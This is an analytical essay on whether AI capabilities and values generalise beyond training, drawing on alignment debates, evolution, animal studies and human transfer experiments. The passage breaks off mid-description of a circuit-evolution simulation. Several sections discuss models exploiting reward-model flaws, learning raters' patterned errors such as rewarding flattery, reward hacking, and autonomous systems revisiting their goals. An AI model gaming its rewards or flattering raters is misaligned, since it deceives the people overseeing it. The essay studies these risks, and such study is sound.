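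People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational) that they could not have derived from observed behaviour alone. A language model may be able to learn these assumptions from text, because people write them down whenever they explain someone's actions.

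### The case that values transfer further

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky. He starts from a conjecture, made in a paper on training language models, that a reward model (which scores answers) usually generalises better than the model it helps to train. Millidge thinks this holds widely, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

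Millidge also points to how developers build reward models, which are often a small extra layer on top of a large language model and get much less attention than the main model. They still work, which suggests that the language model already represents most of what is needed to judge an answer. He attributes this to the training text, which is full of people discussing their values, so a model learns them with almost no extra training. He also argues that uncertainty is easier to handle in judging than in acting, because a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad.

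If Millidge is right, values could guide a system on tasks well beyond anything its trainers know how to do. Steven Byrnes, whose own view is more pessimistic, gives an example in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute. He is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. A model that had learned his preferences would have learned this one before anyone taught it the biology.

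The comparison between judging and achieving an outcome is most convincing when someone has already described the outcome. A system that has to act must first predict what its action will lead to. Nearly everyone can judge that a poisoned river is bad, but far fewer people can tell that a certain factory permit will lead to one. Yudkowsky similarly argues that human overseers cannot tell from an advanced system's plan whether its consequences will be good. A proof is easy to check because every step is on the page, but plans for the real world rarely include every step. Being cautious under uncertainty helps only if the system detects when it is uncertain.

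A larger gap lies between judging well and wanting what one judges to be good. Suppose, with invented figures, that honesty has a description length of 20,000 bits when defined from scratch. Pre-training has already taught the model this concept, so tying the model's behaviour to it might take only 100 bits of further training. Values would then be easy to instil and would apply as widely as the concept does. But pre-training has also taught the model what human raters tend to approve of, and tying its behaviour to that might take 100 bits as well.

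Which of the two a model learns may then depend on whether raters' mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that 2,000 out of 100,000 ratings reward a dishonest answer. If these mistakes are random, a model can match them only by memorising each one, which takes about 14,000 bits in total, and a learner that favours short solutions will ignore them. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as rewarding praise of the rater's own writing, a short rule covers all of them. Yudkowsky expects raters' errors to follow a pattern, so that the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors.

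Millidge concedes part of this and does not claim to fully understand how developers could instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that a reward model may have flaws that a stronger model can find if it is trained directly to maximise the reward model's score. DeepSeek limited its use of preference-based rewards for this reason. A reward model can therefore generalise well on ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual answers that training steers the stronger model towards.

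OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some evidence on whether models can acquire motives as well as knowledge from text. OpenAI compared further training on documents it classed as aligned with further training on misaligned ones. The documents changed the model's behaviour on tests close to the training material, but the two kinds of training gave similar scores on more realistic tests of chat and agent work. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. The results do not contradict Millidge's claim that models learn about human values from text, but they count against expecting models to automatically act on what they learn. They are also slightly reassuring, since the effects of the misaligned documents did not carry over to the realistic tests either.

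Values may not need to transfer perfectly to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares them to image recognition. Image models classify pictures differently from people, and carefully altered images can fool the models but not a person, yet the models can still be reliable enough to use. If today's systems behave acceptably because of a tangle of strange drives, more powerful systems might too. This is a fair reply to the view that only an exact copy of human values is safe. The argument is weaker if a system, or somebody using it, actively searches for cases where its values fail, because such searching is also what makes altered images dangerous.

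### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes proposes that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different systems. Optimists tend to imagine an AI that works with people who can see what it is doing and correct it, while pessimists imagine one that makes discoveries on its own for a long time. How well values transfer may depend on which kind developers build.

Byrnes uses *autonomous learning* to mean producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new outside data. Scientists select ideas partly by experiment and partly by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. This sense can improve with practice.

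When a system learns this way, each discovery gives it options that did not exist in training and new ways of thinking about the old ones. Its abilities can keep up because experiments and consistency checks work in any orderly world and continue to weed out bad ideas, but its values have no comparable check. The system therefore produces more and more situations like those in the invented table where no reader can check the report, including some that nobody thought to list there.

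Close supervision changes this, because a person who discovers something together with an AI can say what they think of the new options before the AI acts on them. Byrnes thinks much of the optimism comes from how people now use language models, with a person judging the ideas and deciding what to keep. In 2025 he judged that no publicly available model could run the whole process by itself to any significant degree. For example, a model could reject a bad idea within one conversation but did not permanently remove it from its stored information. This judgement needs rechecking as models change.

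He doesn't expect people to stay that closely involved, since developers will want systems that can learn on their own. A milder hope is that an autonomous system could keep its good motives by applying its creativity only to its assigned task, such as designing a protein, and never to rethinking its own desires. Byrnes regards this as an open problem. He doesn't think such a system would be safe by default, but he doesn't think the problem is hopeless either. Soares is more pessimistic because he thinks open-ended discovery requires a system to reflect on its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals.

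Byrnes raises a different problem for obedient systems. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries far more risk than benefit, and an AI that simply follows human preferences would help with it. To talk people out of it, an AI would need good judgement that it did not get from their preferences, in which case Millidge's argument would no longer explain where the AI's values come from.

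A reader of Byrnes's review objected that developers specify values in far more detail than evolution did, using legal cases, philosophy books and written rules for behaviour. The reader also expected abilities to grow gradually, so that developers could learn from each generation of models and fix its faults before the next. Byrnes answered that experience with supervised models cannot settle the matter, because the change he worries about had not yet happened. He added that autonomous learning is separate from building larger models, noting that humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

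The reader's second point still has some force. If autonomy increases gradually, developers can let a model learn on its own for a day, then for a week, and measure its honesty before and after each run. Byrnes supports such testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence, since a system that keeps learning will later have ideas and options it did not have during the test.

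## What human and animal evolution shows

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. In 1869 and 1870 he argued that foragers had brains nearly as good as a philosopher's but needed ones only slightly larger than a gorilla's. Selection favours abilities that help an animal survive and reproduce. Higher mathematics did not help foragers do either, yet their descendants can learn it. Wallace concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human development.

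Few scientists accept his conclusion, but he raised a real puzzle about transfer. If natural selection is a kind of training, it trained human ancestors to find food, mates and allies, yet it produced minds that can do algebra. Human evolution is also the standard example of values that failed to transfer.

### Hunting armadillos and doing science

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) begins his answer to Wallace by arguing that foraging takes far more reasoning than Wallace supposed. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, speed and armour, which improve only over many generations. Humans get past these defences within a lifetime by working out causes and effects and by cooperating.

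Pinker cites an account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. Hunters recognise an active burrow by the insects around its entrance. They burn material from old termite nests to fill the burrow with smoke, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after the hunters found nothing in several holes, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot knocking, dug at that spot and found the armadillo. No fixed trick would have covered all of this, so selection seems to have worked on a wide range of problems. When problems vary that widely, a general method can outperform a collection of separate ones.

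Pinker's second step explains how such a mind can go from thinking about armadillos to doing science. People reuse their ways of thinking about space and force for subjects that involve neither, a process he calls *metaphorical abstraction*. English speakers say that a messenger went to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred and that a light went from green to red. The same inferences work in each case. If the messenger has moved from Paris to Istanbul, he is in Istanbul now and was not there before, just as Lisa owns a book now and did not before if Michael has given it to her. People can also apply their reasoning about force to causes, because both involve asking what would have happened otherwise. Language then lets people combine these simple pieces into complicated thoughts.

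Some evidence suggests that people think with these metaphors as well as speak with them. Children make errors they cannot have copied from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which treats time as space. In several experiments that Pinker cites, a simple spatial task interfered with people's thinking about time and possession. These findings show that people connect space with time and possession. They are weaker evidence that this connection makes science possible, although Pinker also points to the role of analogies in teaching and discovery.

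Pinker concedes that humans do not readily reason in the abstract. In most times and places, people have counted "one, two, many" and estimated anything larger. Their intuitive physics resembles a medieval theory in which a moving object carries a push that gradually runs out. To learn chemistry, students have to stop thinking of a substance as having an essence and start picturing tiny objects joined together. Natural selection gave people the capacity to learn these subjects but very little skill at them before they are taught. Even hunting takes years to learn. He cites data showing that men in foraging societies produce less food than they eat until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32.

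Other explanations of human intelligence fit the comparison with AI training less well. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah required, and proposes mate choice as the explanation. If so, part of the human mind evolved because it impressed potential mates, which is quite unlike being rewarded for correct answers. Pinker thinks such additional explanations are unnecessary because reasoning, cooperation and language are so plainly useful.

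### General ability in mice and monkeys

If ordinary problems of survival tend to select for general ability, other animals should have some of it too. Their minds might instead be made of *modules*, each of which solves only one problem. A digging wasp, for example, has to begin the whole sequence again if it is interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, expect selection to favour modules for problems that recur in the same form over many generations, since modules are fast and reliable. They expect it to favour general intelligence when problems are unpredictable.

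To look for a general ability, researchers give many animals of one species several different tasks. If the species has such an ability, animals that do well on one task should tend to do well on the others, which there would be no particular reason to expect if they had only separate modules. Researchers calculate the single factor, known as *g*, that accounts for the most variation in scores. In humans it accounts for about 40%. Burkart and colleagues report 30% to 40% for most studies of rodents, which typically learn mazes, distinguish odours and learn to avoid unpleasant events. One study of rhesus macaques, with six tasks, found 48%.

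These percentages look more impressive than they are, because a factor chosen to account for as much variation as possible will always account for some. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, and there are k tasks, then:

share of variation = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Six unrelated tasks would give a share of 17%, and chance would push it higher in a small sample. The macaques' 48% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between tasks. Galsworthy and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found a share of 31% in 40 mice tested on six tasks. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so a mouse's score on one task accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another. Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice and found no general factor.

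Still, the correlations in mice seem to reflect something more than anxiety, fear or physical fitness, which did not fully explain *g* in the studies that checked. *g* also predicted how well mice did on problems closer to reasoning, such as finding an efficient way to search a complex maze, or working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones.

Two experiments in the review come close to testing transfer directly. In the first, mice practised tasks that strained their working memory, and their *g* rose, mainly because they became better at ignoring distractions. The effect was smaller when the practice demanded less attention, so handling and familiarity with the laboratory cannot explain all of it. In the second, young mice exposed to new surroundings explored more as adults, but their *g* was no higher than that of mice without this experience. Variety alone therefore did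 not transfer as demanding practice did, but new surroundings are a poor stand-in for varied tasks because the mice did not have to solve anything in them.

Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object to drawing conclusions about minds from *g* because they regard it as a statistical summary of how scores vary, not a trait of any animal. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which several separate abilities help each other develop during childhood. Scores on different tests would then rise together even though no general ability existed at the start. This objection is hard to answer with correlations alone. Experiments that train one ability and measure the others are better evidence, but the review found only a handful of primate studies of any kind.

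### Birds in unfamiliar places

An animal released far from home has to deal with food, predators and weather that its ancestors never met. An analysis of 645 introductions of birds to new regions by people, covering 195 species, found that birds with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The analysis accounted for the effort people put into each introduction and for similarities between closely related species. Larger-brained species also invented new ways of feeding more often, which suggests that flexible behaviour helped them establish themselves.

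This tests the animals outside the conditions that shaped them, and general ability of some kind seems to have improved the results. The new conditions were often only modestly different, though, since a bird that learns to eat from unfamiliar plants is still looking for food.

The biologists Botero and Fristoe found evidence that some bird species evolved large brains before they moved into variable environments, Birding Wire reported. Why their brains had become large remained an open question. The finding supports the claim that general ability is useful in new conditions, but it does not show that variety produces general ability, as developers hope varied tasks will in models.

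### Children, apes and culture

Herrmann, Call and colleagues made the most direct comparison between humans and other apes in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). They gave the same large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tests measured physical skills, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools. Others measured social skills, such as following a gesture or copying a demonstrated solution.

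The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests. On the social tests the children were well ahead of both ape species, most clearly in social learning, where they had to copy a solution they had been shown. If humans were simply better at reasoning in general, the children should have led on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills appear early and let children learn what other people know.

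A small advantage in learning from others can grow into an enormous difference in what adults can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation of a group makes ten useful discoveries and passes on a fixed fraction of everything it knows. The group's stock of knowledge settles at:

stock = discoveries per generation ÷ (1 − fraction passed on)

A group's stock of knowledge settles at 20 discoveries if half of it reaches the next generation, and at 1,000 if 99% does. After enough generations, the second group has fifty times as much to work with, even though the individuals in both groups are equally inventive.

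The result has limits. The children were only two and a half, so an advantage in physical reasoning might appear later without any help from culture. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured children on the social ones. When other researchers gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Either apes have little more general ability than monkeys, or the tests do not detect such differences well and could have missed a human advantage too.

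Researchers also disagree about how much of human intelligence culture explains. *The origins of human cumulative culture* attributes humans' mental abilities to selection for passing on knowledge, and places humans at the top of a scale that other species share. Pinker sees no need to make culture the main explanation, since knowledge is worth sharing only if somebody can acquire it. Burkart and colleagues offer a way to combine the two views. Animals appear to copy others using general learning mechanisms, and an animal that has watched a skill still has to practise it alone. Selection for learning from others would therefore improve general learning as well. Octopuses are hard to explain by culture alone, because they are highly intelligent but mostly live alone and die young.

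### What the Moon landing shows

Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and Soares both use the Moon landing as their example of abilities extending far beyond training. Soares points out that humans could build a rocket without first going through many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He adds that long-standing animal records, such as the highest speed and altitude in flight and the heaviest load carried, rose sharply once humans arrived.

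Natural selection never rewarded rocketry, so rocketry was an unseen domain for that stage of training. But the engineers who built rockets had spent years at school and university, inherited centuries of physics, and learned from rockets that exploded. The case shows that selection on one set of problems can produce a creature able to *learn* almost anything, given teachers, time and a chance to fail. This is encouraging for developers who want a model that can learn an unfamiliar job while doing it, but it is not evidence that a model will perform well in a new field without studying it.

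Soares expects AI systems to go through a sudden change like the one that separated humans from other apes. Some critics reply that culture caused the human change, and that AI cannot repeat it because AI starts from human culture. Soares mentions this reply without arguing against it. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, developed it in 2023. As Byrnes summarizes it in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Pope argues that humans pass on far more ideas than other animals do, that language models are already like humans in this respect, and that the step from hardly any culture to a great deal of it can happen only once.

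Byrnes answers that passing on ideas is only one part of autonomous learning, and he expects a large change when AI systems can do all of it. He also does not think the human change was a single event. He is confident that someone who skipped forward another 100,000 years would be even more surprised than someone who skipped from the Stone Age to the present. Pope's point weakens the case for expecting an identical jump, but it does not rule out a jump with a different cause.

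### Selection for fitness and the invention of contraception

The argument about values starts from selection for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. This selection gave human ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to behave in ways that spread their genes. Soares stresses that these ancestors could not have been eating or having sex in order to raise their fitness, since they could not reason about such things. Their descendants can, but they have not switched to pursuing fitness. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about genes.

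Soares points out that clever humans are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their appetites with the goal that natural selection favoured. Greater intelligence improved their reasoning without changing their aims. He calls the same split in AI systems the "sharp left turn".

So he puts little weight on tests in which language models answer moral questions well. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this does not make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. Yudkowsky adds that, on his rough dates, human behaviour still served fitness when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, and stopped doing so only with a late burst of technology. On this account, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence about what comes next.

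The biology behind this is not controversial. Burkart and colleagues, who are not writing about AI, observe that animals and humans do not normally have fitness in mind. They pursue innate goals that serve fitness on average but can do harm outside the environment in which they evolved, as the human taste for sugar, fat and salt does. Burkart and colleagues add that learned preferences can partly correct innate ones, because young animals copy adults, which have at least survived.

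The inference from humans to AI is weaker. No human had the concept of genetic fitness while selection was shaping human desires, so no desire could be attached to it. But a language model already has the concept of honesty when its developers try to make it honest. People who have learned about fitness still don't pursue it, but they learned about it after their desires were in place. The human case therefore provides little evidence about training a model that already has the right concept.

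### Pope's objection and the story of Ev

Pope also objects that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Evolution shaped the rules by which brains learn, while learning from culture within a lifetime shaped the minds themselves. Selection could only favour some genes over others and leave the rest to experience; it could not directly adjust a person's desires. Training changes a model's internal numbers directly, so evolution's failure to make people want fitness is weak evidence that training will fail to make models honest.

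Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI development. He prefers to compare the genome to the code that developers write, and a human lifetime to training. Evolution then corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings in the code. He then rebuilds the argument without evolution.

In his story, a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to be about as genetically successful as possible, given what everyone else is doing. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives. Pain teaches them to avoid injury, and sweet tastes reward them for eating fruit when they are hungry. She tests the design in the Africa of that time, adjusts it and leaves, then returns in 2025.

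Much of what she finds would surprise her. People care intensely about things she could not have predicted, such as the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. They alter the drives she gave them, with drugs that reduce hunger and hormones that prevent pregnancy. They have also invented things that satisfy those drives more directly than anything in her test environment did. For example, she gave them a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and they now satisfy it by exploring imaginary worlds in video games.

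Byrnes sees a drift towards *reward hacking* in these inventions, though he thinks individuals can resist it. He does not want to take cocaine, for example, even though it would stimulate his brain's reward system. People's most cherished values come from social instincts, which technology has so far had little success in exploiting. He worries that artificial companions could change that.

The story answers Pope's objection, because Ev designs drives and lets learning do the rest, much as a developer might. But it is somewhat weaker than the original argument, because Ev is fictional and, as Byrnes admits, can be assigned any final goal. She might be delighted or appalled if humans someday replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule. The story shows that a designer should expect surprises from creatures that keep inventing things, but not that the surprises will be bad. Ev also stayed away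 for 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a difference.

### How far people still serve fitness

Other writers dispute the premise that human values failed to transfer. Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and was never a target. People still like sweet food, eat when they are hungry and enjoy sex, so the drives that selection produced still work. Jacob Cannell, in 2023, and Katja Grace, in 2024, argued that humans have not done badly even when judged by fitness. As Byrnes summarises their case, humans have not died out, most people still want children and have some, and their descendants may one day settle other planets.

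The two sides largely agree about the facts and apply different standards to them:

| Standard | How humans measure up |
|---|---|
| People want to spread their genes for its own sake | Almost nobody does |
| People keep the drives that selection gave them | They do, but they often satisfy them in ways that no longer spread genes |
| People have as many surviving descendants as they could | Most countries are below the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep numbers steady |
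| The species survives and spreads | It has done so up to now, and about eight billion people are alive |

Soares's argument concerns the top row. To show how badly humans do there, Byrnes argues that if people wanted fitness for its own sake, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Cannell and Grace rely mostly on the bottom row, but a large population is an odd measure of fitness because fitness is relative. Selection favours genes that spread faster than their rivals within the species, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

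For AI, the right standard depends on what developers need. If acceptable behaviour is enough, the survival of the species is an encouraging precedent. If small departures become dangerous as a system gains power, the third row is more relevant. A country with 1.5 births per woman, no migration and unchanged death rates would shrink to about 71% of its size in one generation and about 19% in five, even if nobody there disliked children.

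### What one lineage can show

Human evolution shows that selection for survival can produce a general learner, but not how often it does. Humans are a single case, and a biased one, because only a species that reasons abstractly can ask where its reasoning came from, however rare such species are. Natural selection has acted on an enormous number of other lineages without producing another that does algebra. Animal studies help a little, because they suggest that weaker forms of general ability are more common. But nobody can rerun human evolution with fewer kinds of problem to see whether reasoning still appears, except in very simplified simulations.

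The evidence about values comes from more than one species. When a species' surroundings change, its drives often stop serving fitness. Humans are unique in having changed their own surroundings and understood what they were doing. Human history gives good reason to expect that drives fitted to one environment will stop serving their original purpose in another if nobody corrects them. But it offers no example of a designer who watched the drives at work, noticed the first signs of trouble and changed them.

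## What training people on varied tasks shows

For more than a century, psychologists have trained people on one task and measured their performance on another, largely to test an old theory of education called *formal discipline*. The theory holds that learning the rules of one subject improves thinking about others, which is close to what AI developers expect of training on mathematics and code. As Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett recount in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Plato urged statesmen to study arithmetic because he believed that it made even dull people quicker, and European educators later taught Latin and Greek to train the mind.

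### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the theory experimentally. They measured people's performance on several tasks, drilled them on one, and measured again. In one experiment, people practised marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*. In another, they guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they were much better at judging rectangles, but they had improved less at judging other shapes of similar size, and some had not improved at those at all.

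Skill didn't spread uniformly, even from one size to the next. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 on areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like that could be luck, but chance could not plausibly explain the jumps in four of the six sets of results checked.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two share identical elements. An element could be an idea. For example, someone who has learned what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can compare a triangle with it. An element could also be a habit, such as adding a little to every estimate, which one person began doing after noticing that he always guessed too low. On this theory, algebra helps with contract law only as far as the two use the same steps. How much they share depends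 on how abstract an element can be. If "check each step" counts as an element, the theory allows a good deal of transfer between very different tasks.

The experiments had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement on other tasks may have come from taking the same test twice. Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured how well people did on the new task, not how fast they could learn it. The results therefore don't test Baxter's theorem, which predicts faster learning.

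### Memory training, games, music and chess

Modern programmes often train *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, in the hope of improving reasoning generally. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined ten meta-analyses, each of which pools many separate studies. Four covered working-memory training, and the others covered video games, music, chess and games that involve exercise. Together they had almost 22,000 participants. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the measure of benefit is:

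effect = (gain of trained group − gain of control group) ÷ standard deviation of scores before training

On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points. The measured effect of training depends heavily on what the control group does. People who know they are getting brain training may try harder on the final test, so the better studies use *active* controls, who spend the time on another demanding activity.

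| Training and test | All control groups | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory training, tested on memory | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Memory training, tested on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, tested on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Training still improves performance on similar tasks (near transfer) but has almost no effect on dissimilar ones (far transfer) when the comparison group does another activity instead. With these active controls, the effect of music lessons fell from 0.19 to 0.03. The effect of chess fell from 0.13 to 0.05, though only three chess studies had such controls.

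The last column corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This correction involves some judgement because the team generally chose the estimate closest to zero where the statistics gave no sign of a real effect, so the final 0.00 looks more exact than it is. But the correction changes little when the controls are active. When the team pooled the 134 samples with active controls directly, far transfer was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The top of that range is about one IQ point.

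Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer reflects a better memory. A better memory should also improve reasoning, but reasoning did not improve, so people may only have become better at memory tests.

They call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, which is more than these studies can support. The programmes typically lasted weeks or months, and most drilled one kind of activity, so they didn't test whether varied practice transfers. Comparing trainees with active controls also hides any benefit that both groups' activities share, just as comparing a model trained on mathematics with a chat-trained one can hide a benefit of the mathematics training. But such a shared benefit can't be large, since the effect against all controls was still under two IQ points.

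### What a year of school adds

School lasts much longer and covers many more subjects. People who stay in education longer score higher on IQ tests, but this could partly reflect a tendency for people with higher scores to stay longer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob tried to separate the effect of education from this tendency in a 2018 meta-analysis of 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. They found a benefit of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* describes the three research designs behind that range.

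The largest estimate, 5.23 points, comes from cut-off dates for starting school. Children born a few weeks apart on either side of the date are almost the same age but differ by a full year of schooling.

Extending basic education by a year raised IQ by 2.06 points on average. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an example from Norway, where the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change at different times, more or less at random. Researchers compared the IQ scores of over 100,000 men, tested at 19 when they entered military service, and found that each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 points.

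The smallest estimate, 1.20 points for a year of higher education, comes from following people over time and adjusting for their earlier IQ. It is also the least secure, because the earlier test is never perfectly accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that future university students have an average ability of 110 and everyone else 95. One person from each group scores 100 at age 11, on a test where 90% of the variation within each group reflects real differences. The best estimate of each person's ability is then:

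0.9 × score + 0.1 × group average

This gives 101 for the future student and 99.5 for the other person. This 1.5-point gap exists before any university teaching, but over a three-year degree it would look like a benefit of half a point a year. A model that allows for this kind of error finds a smaller effect of higher education.

The two stronger designs give good evidence that schooling raises test scores, but it is harder to tell what the scores measure. An IQ score combines several tests, so it could rise by five points because a child reasons a little better about everything, or because the child knows many more words. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that schools mainly teach particular knowledge and skills. Schools might still raise reasoning scores by regularly requiring students to reason, or by teaching useful strategies and test-taking skills.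 A gain in test-taking skill would be like a model learning to format its answers.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary addressed this question in their 2015 paper, which describes the Norwegian reform. Sala and colleagues cite it as evidence that education has only a modest effect on general ability. So the rise in IQ scores is weaker evidence for broad transfer than its size suggests.

### Which subjects improve everyday reasoning

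Lehman and colleagues tested whether graduate students apply the methods of their subject to ordinary life. They asked why the leading batter usually has an average of about .450 two weeks into a baseball season, when nobody has ever finished a season that high. The right explanation is that a high average over a few games may be luck. The wrong answers were that stress or better pitching brings the average down. Another question was about a mayor who credits his police chief with a 12% fall in crime. The best objection is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.

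The team tested students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. Psychology students improved greatly on such questions, and medical students substantially. Law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement. Practice at the test can't explain this, because other students who took it twice, about six weeks apart, did no better the second time.

A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles compared first-year students with a separate group of third-years. In the social branches of psychology, first-years got 40.5% of these questions right and third-years got 64.2%. In chemistry the figures were 29.0% and 33.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Third-years in the laboratory branches of psychology did no better than first-years either, though the study included only 17 students from those branches.

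Chemistry is hard, so difficulty alone does not seem to produce transfer. Lehman and colleagues argue that transfer depends on which rules a subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with small samples and causes that are hard to separate, and early training in chemistry rarely involves either. Law students did improve at problems about what follows from an if-then rule, such as deciding which health forms an airport official must turn over to check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. Lawyers get plenty of practice with rules like this one, which set out permissions and obligations.

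Teaching the abstract logic directly was much less effective. In earlier experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, a whole course in logic did not help people with if-then problems, but a brief lesson on obligations did. Training in statistics transferred more widely. People who learned it using one kind of event improved just as much at reasoning about quite different kinds. Lehman and colleagues suggest that rules transfer best when people have already partly learned them from daily life.

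They present these findings as a correction to Thorndike, but his theory fits them if a rule such as "small samples mislead" counts as a shared element. In that case, the findings show what kind of element transfers widely. For AI, they suggest that practice on mathematics and code will help with other tasks that use the same methods, and that a model needs practice with uncertain evidence to get better at weighing it.

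The students chose their own subjects, which weakens the evidence because people drawn to psychology may be readier to absorb statistics. The most important groups were also small. The two-year comparison included 24 psychologists and 18 chemists, after 13 of the original 31 chemists had left their programme.

### Honesty across settings

The classic work on values is *Studies in the nature of character* (Hartshorne, May and colleagues, 1928), which includes tests of deceit that gave children chances to be dishonest in various settings. The correlations between settings were low, so knowing that a child had cheated on one test did little to predict whether that child would cheat on another. This suggests that honesty is largely a collection of habits tied to particular situations, much as Thorndike and Woodworth thought skills were.

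Later psychologists replied that one test is a poor measure of anyone's character. Whether a child cheats on a given afternoon depends partly on mood and temptation, and these influences tend to cancel out over many tests. If any two single tests have a correlation of r, then two separate sets of k tests have a correlation of:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If any two tests of honesty correlate at only 0.2, two sets of ten such tests still correlate at 0.71. A child who is unusually honest across ten situations will therefore probably be unusually honest across ten others.

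Both sides can be right, because they are predicting different things. Averages predict other averages well, but they predict behaviour on a single new occasion much less well. With the same r of 0.2, a set of ten tests correlates at only 0.38 with behaviour in one further situation, and no number of tests can raise that above 0.45. Someone choosing an employee may care mostly about average honesty, but someone worried about a single disastrous lie needs to predict behaviour on one occasion, which is harder.

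Neither result measures transfer directly. Thorndike and Woodworth warned that two abilities may be correlated because people are born with both. Honesty could be consistent across situations because it is also inborn, or because parents teach it in all situations at once.

### Small doses and experienced learners

Training studies on people involve far less practice than AI training. Thorndike and Woodworth's volunteers made one or two thousand guesses, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during its reinforcement learning. If a 1,000-hour school year added 2.06 IQ points and gains were proportional to hours, a 10-hour memory course would add about 0.02 points. The typical study in Sala and colleagues' analysis had about 20 people per group, and they calculate that reliably detecting an effect of even 0.30 standard deviations, or 4.5 IQ points, takes around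 175 per group. Finding no far transfer after a short course is therefore compatible with some transfer after a very long one.

The people in these studies could also reason before they started. Adults have spent decades solving problems, so they may have little left to learn from a few weeks of puzzles. The estimated effects of schooling are largest for young children and smallest for university students. This would be consistent with people learning general methods mostly when they are young, but the difference in research designs could also produce that pattern.

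A base model resembles an adult in that its pre-training has already covered nearly every subject, which suggests that further practice in mathematics would produce little far transfer. But there is more room to elicit existing knowledge from a base model than from most adults, who can usually apply what they know when asked.

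## Experiments with small learning systems

Nobody has a full record of what a person or a large language model learned before an experiment began. Small learning systems avoid this problem because they start from random settings and train only on tasks that researchers create, so researchers can be certain that a test task is new to the system. But these tasks are much simpler than anything a customer would pay for.

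### Evolution under changing goals

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of electronic circuits on a computer. Each circuit had four inputs, x, y, w and z, which could be 0 or 1, and a string of bits served as its genome and determined its wiring. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. Fitter circuits left more descendants, and random mutations changed the wiring. One of the goals was:

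(x differs from y) OR (w differs from z)

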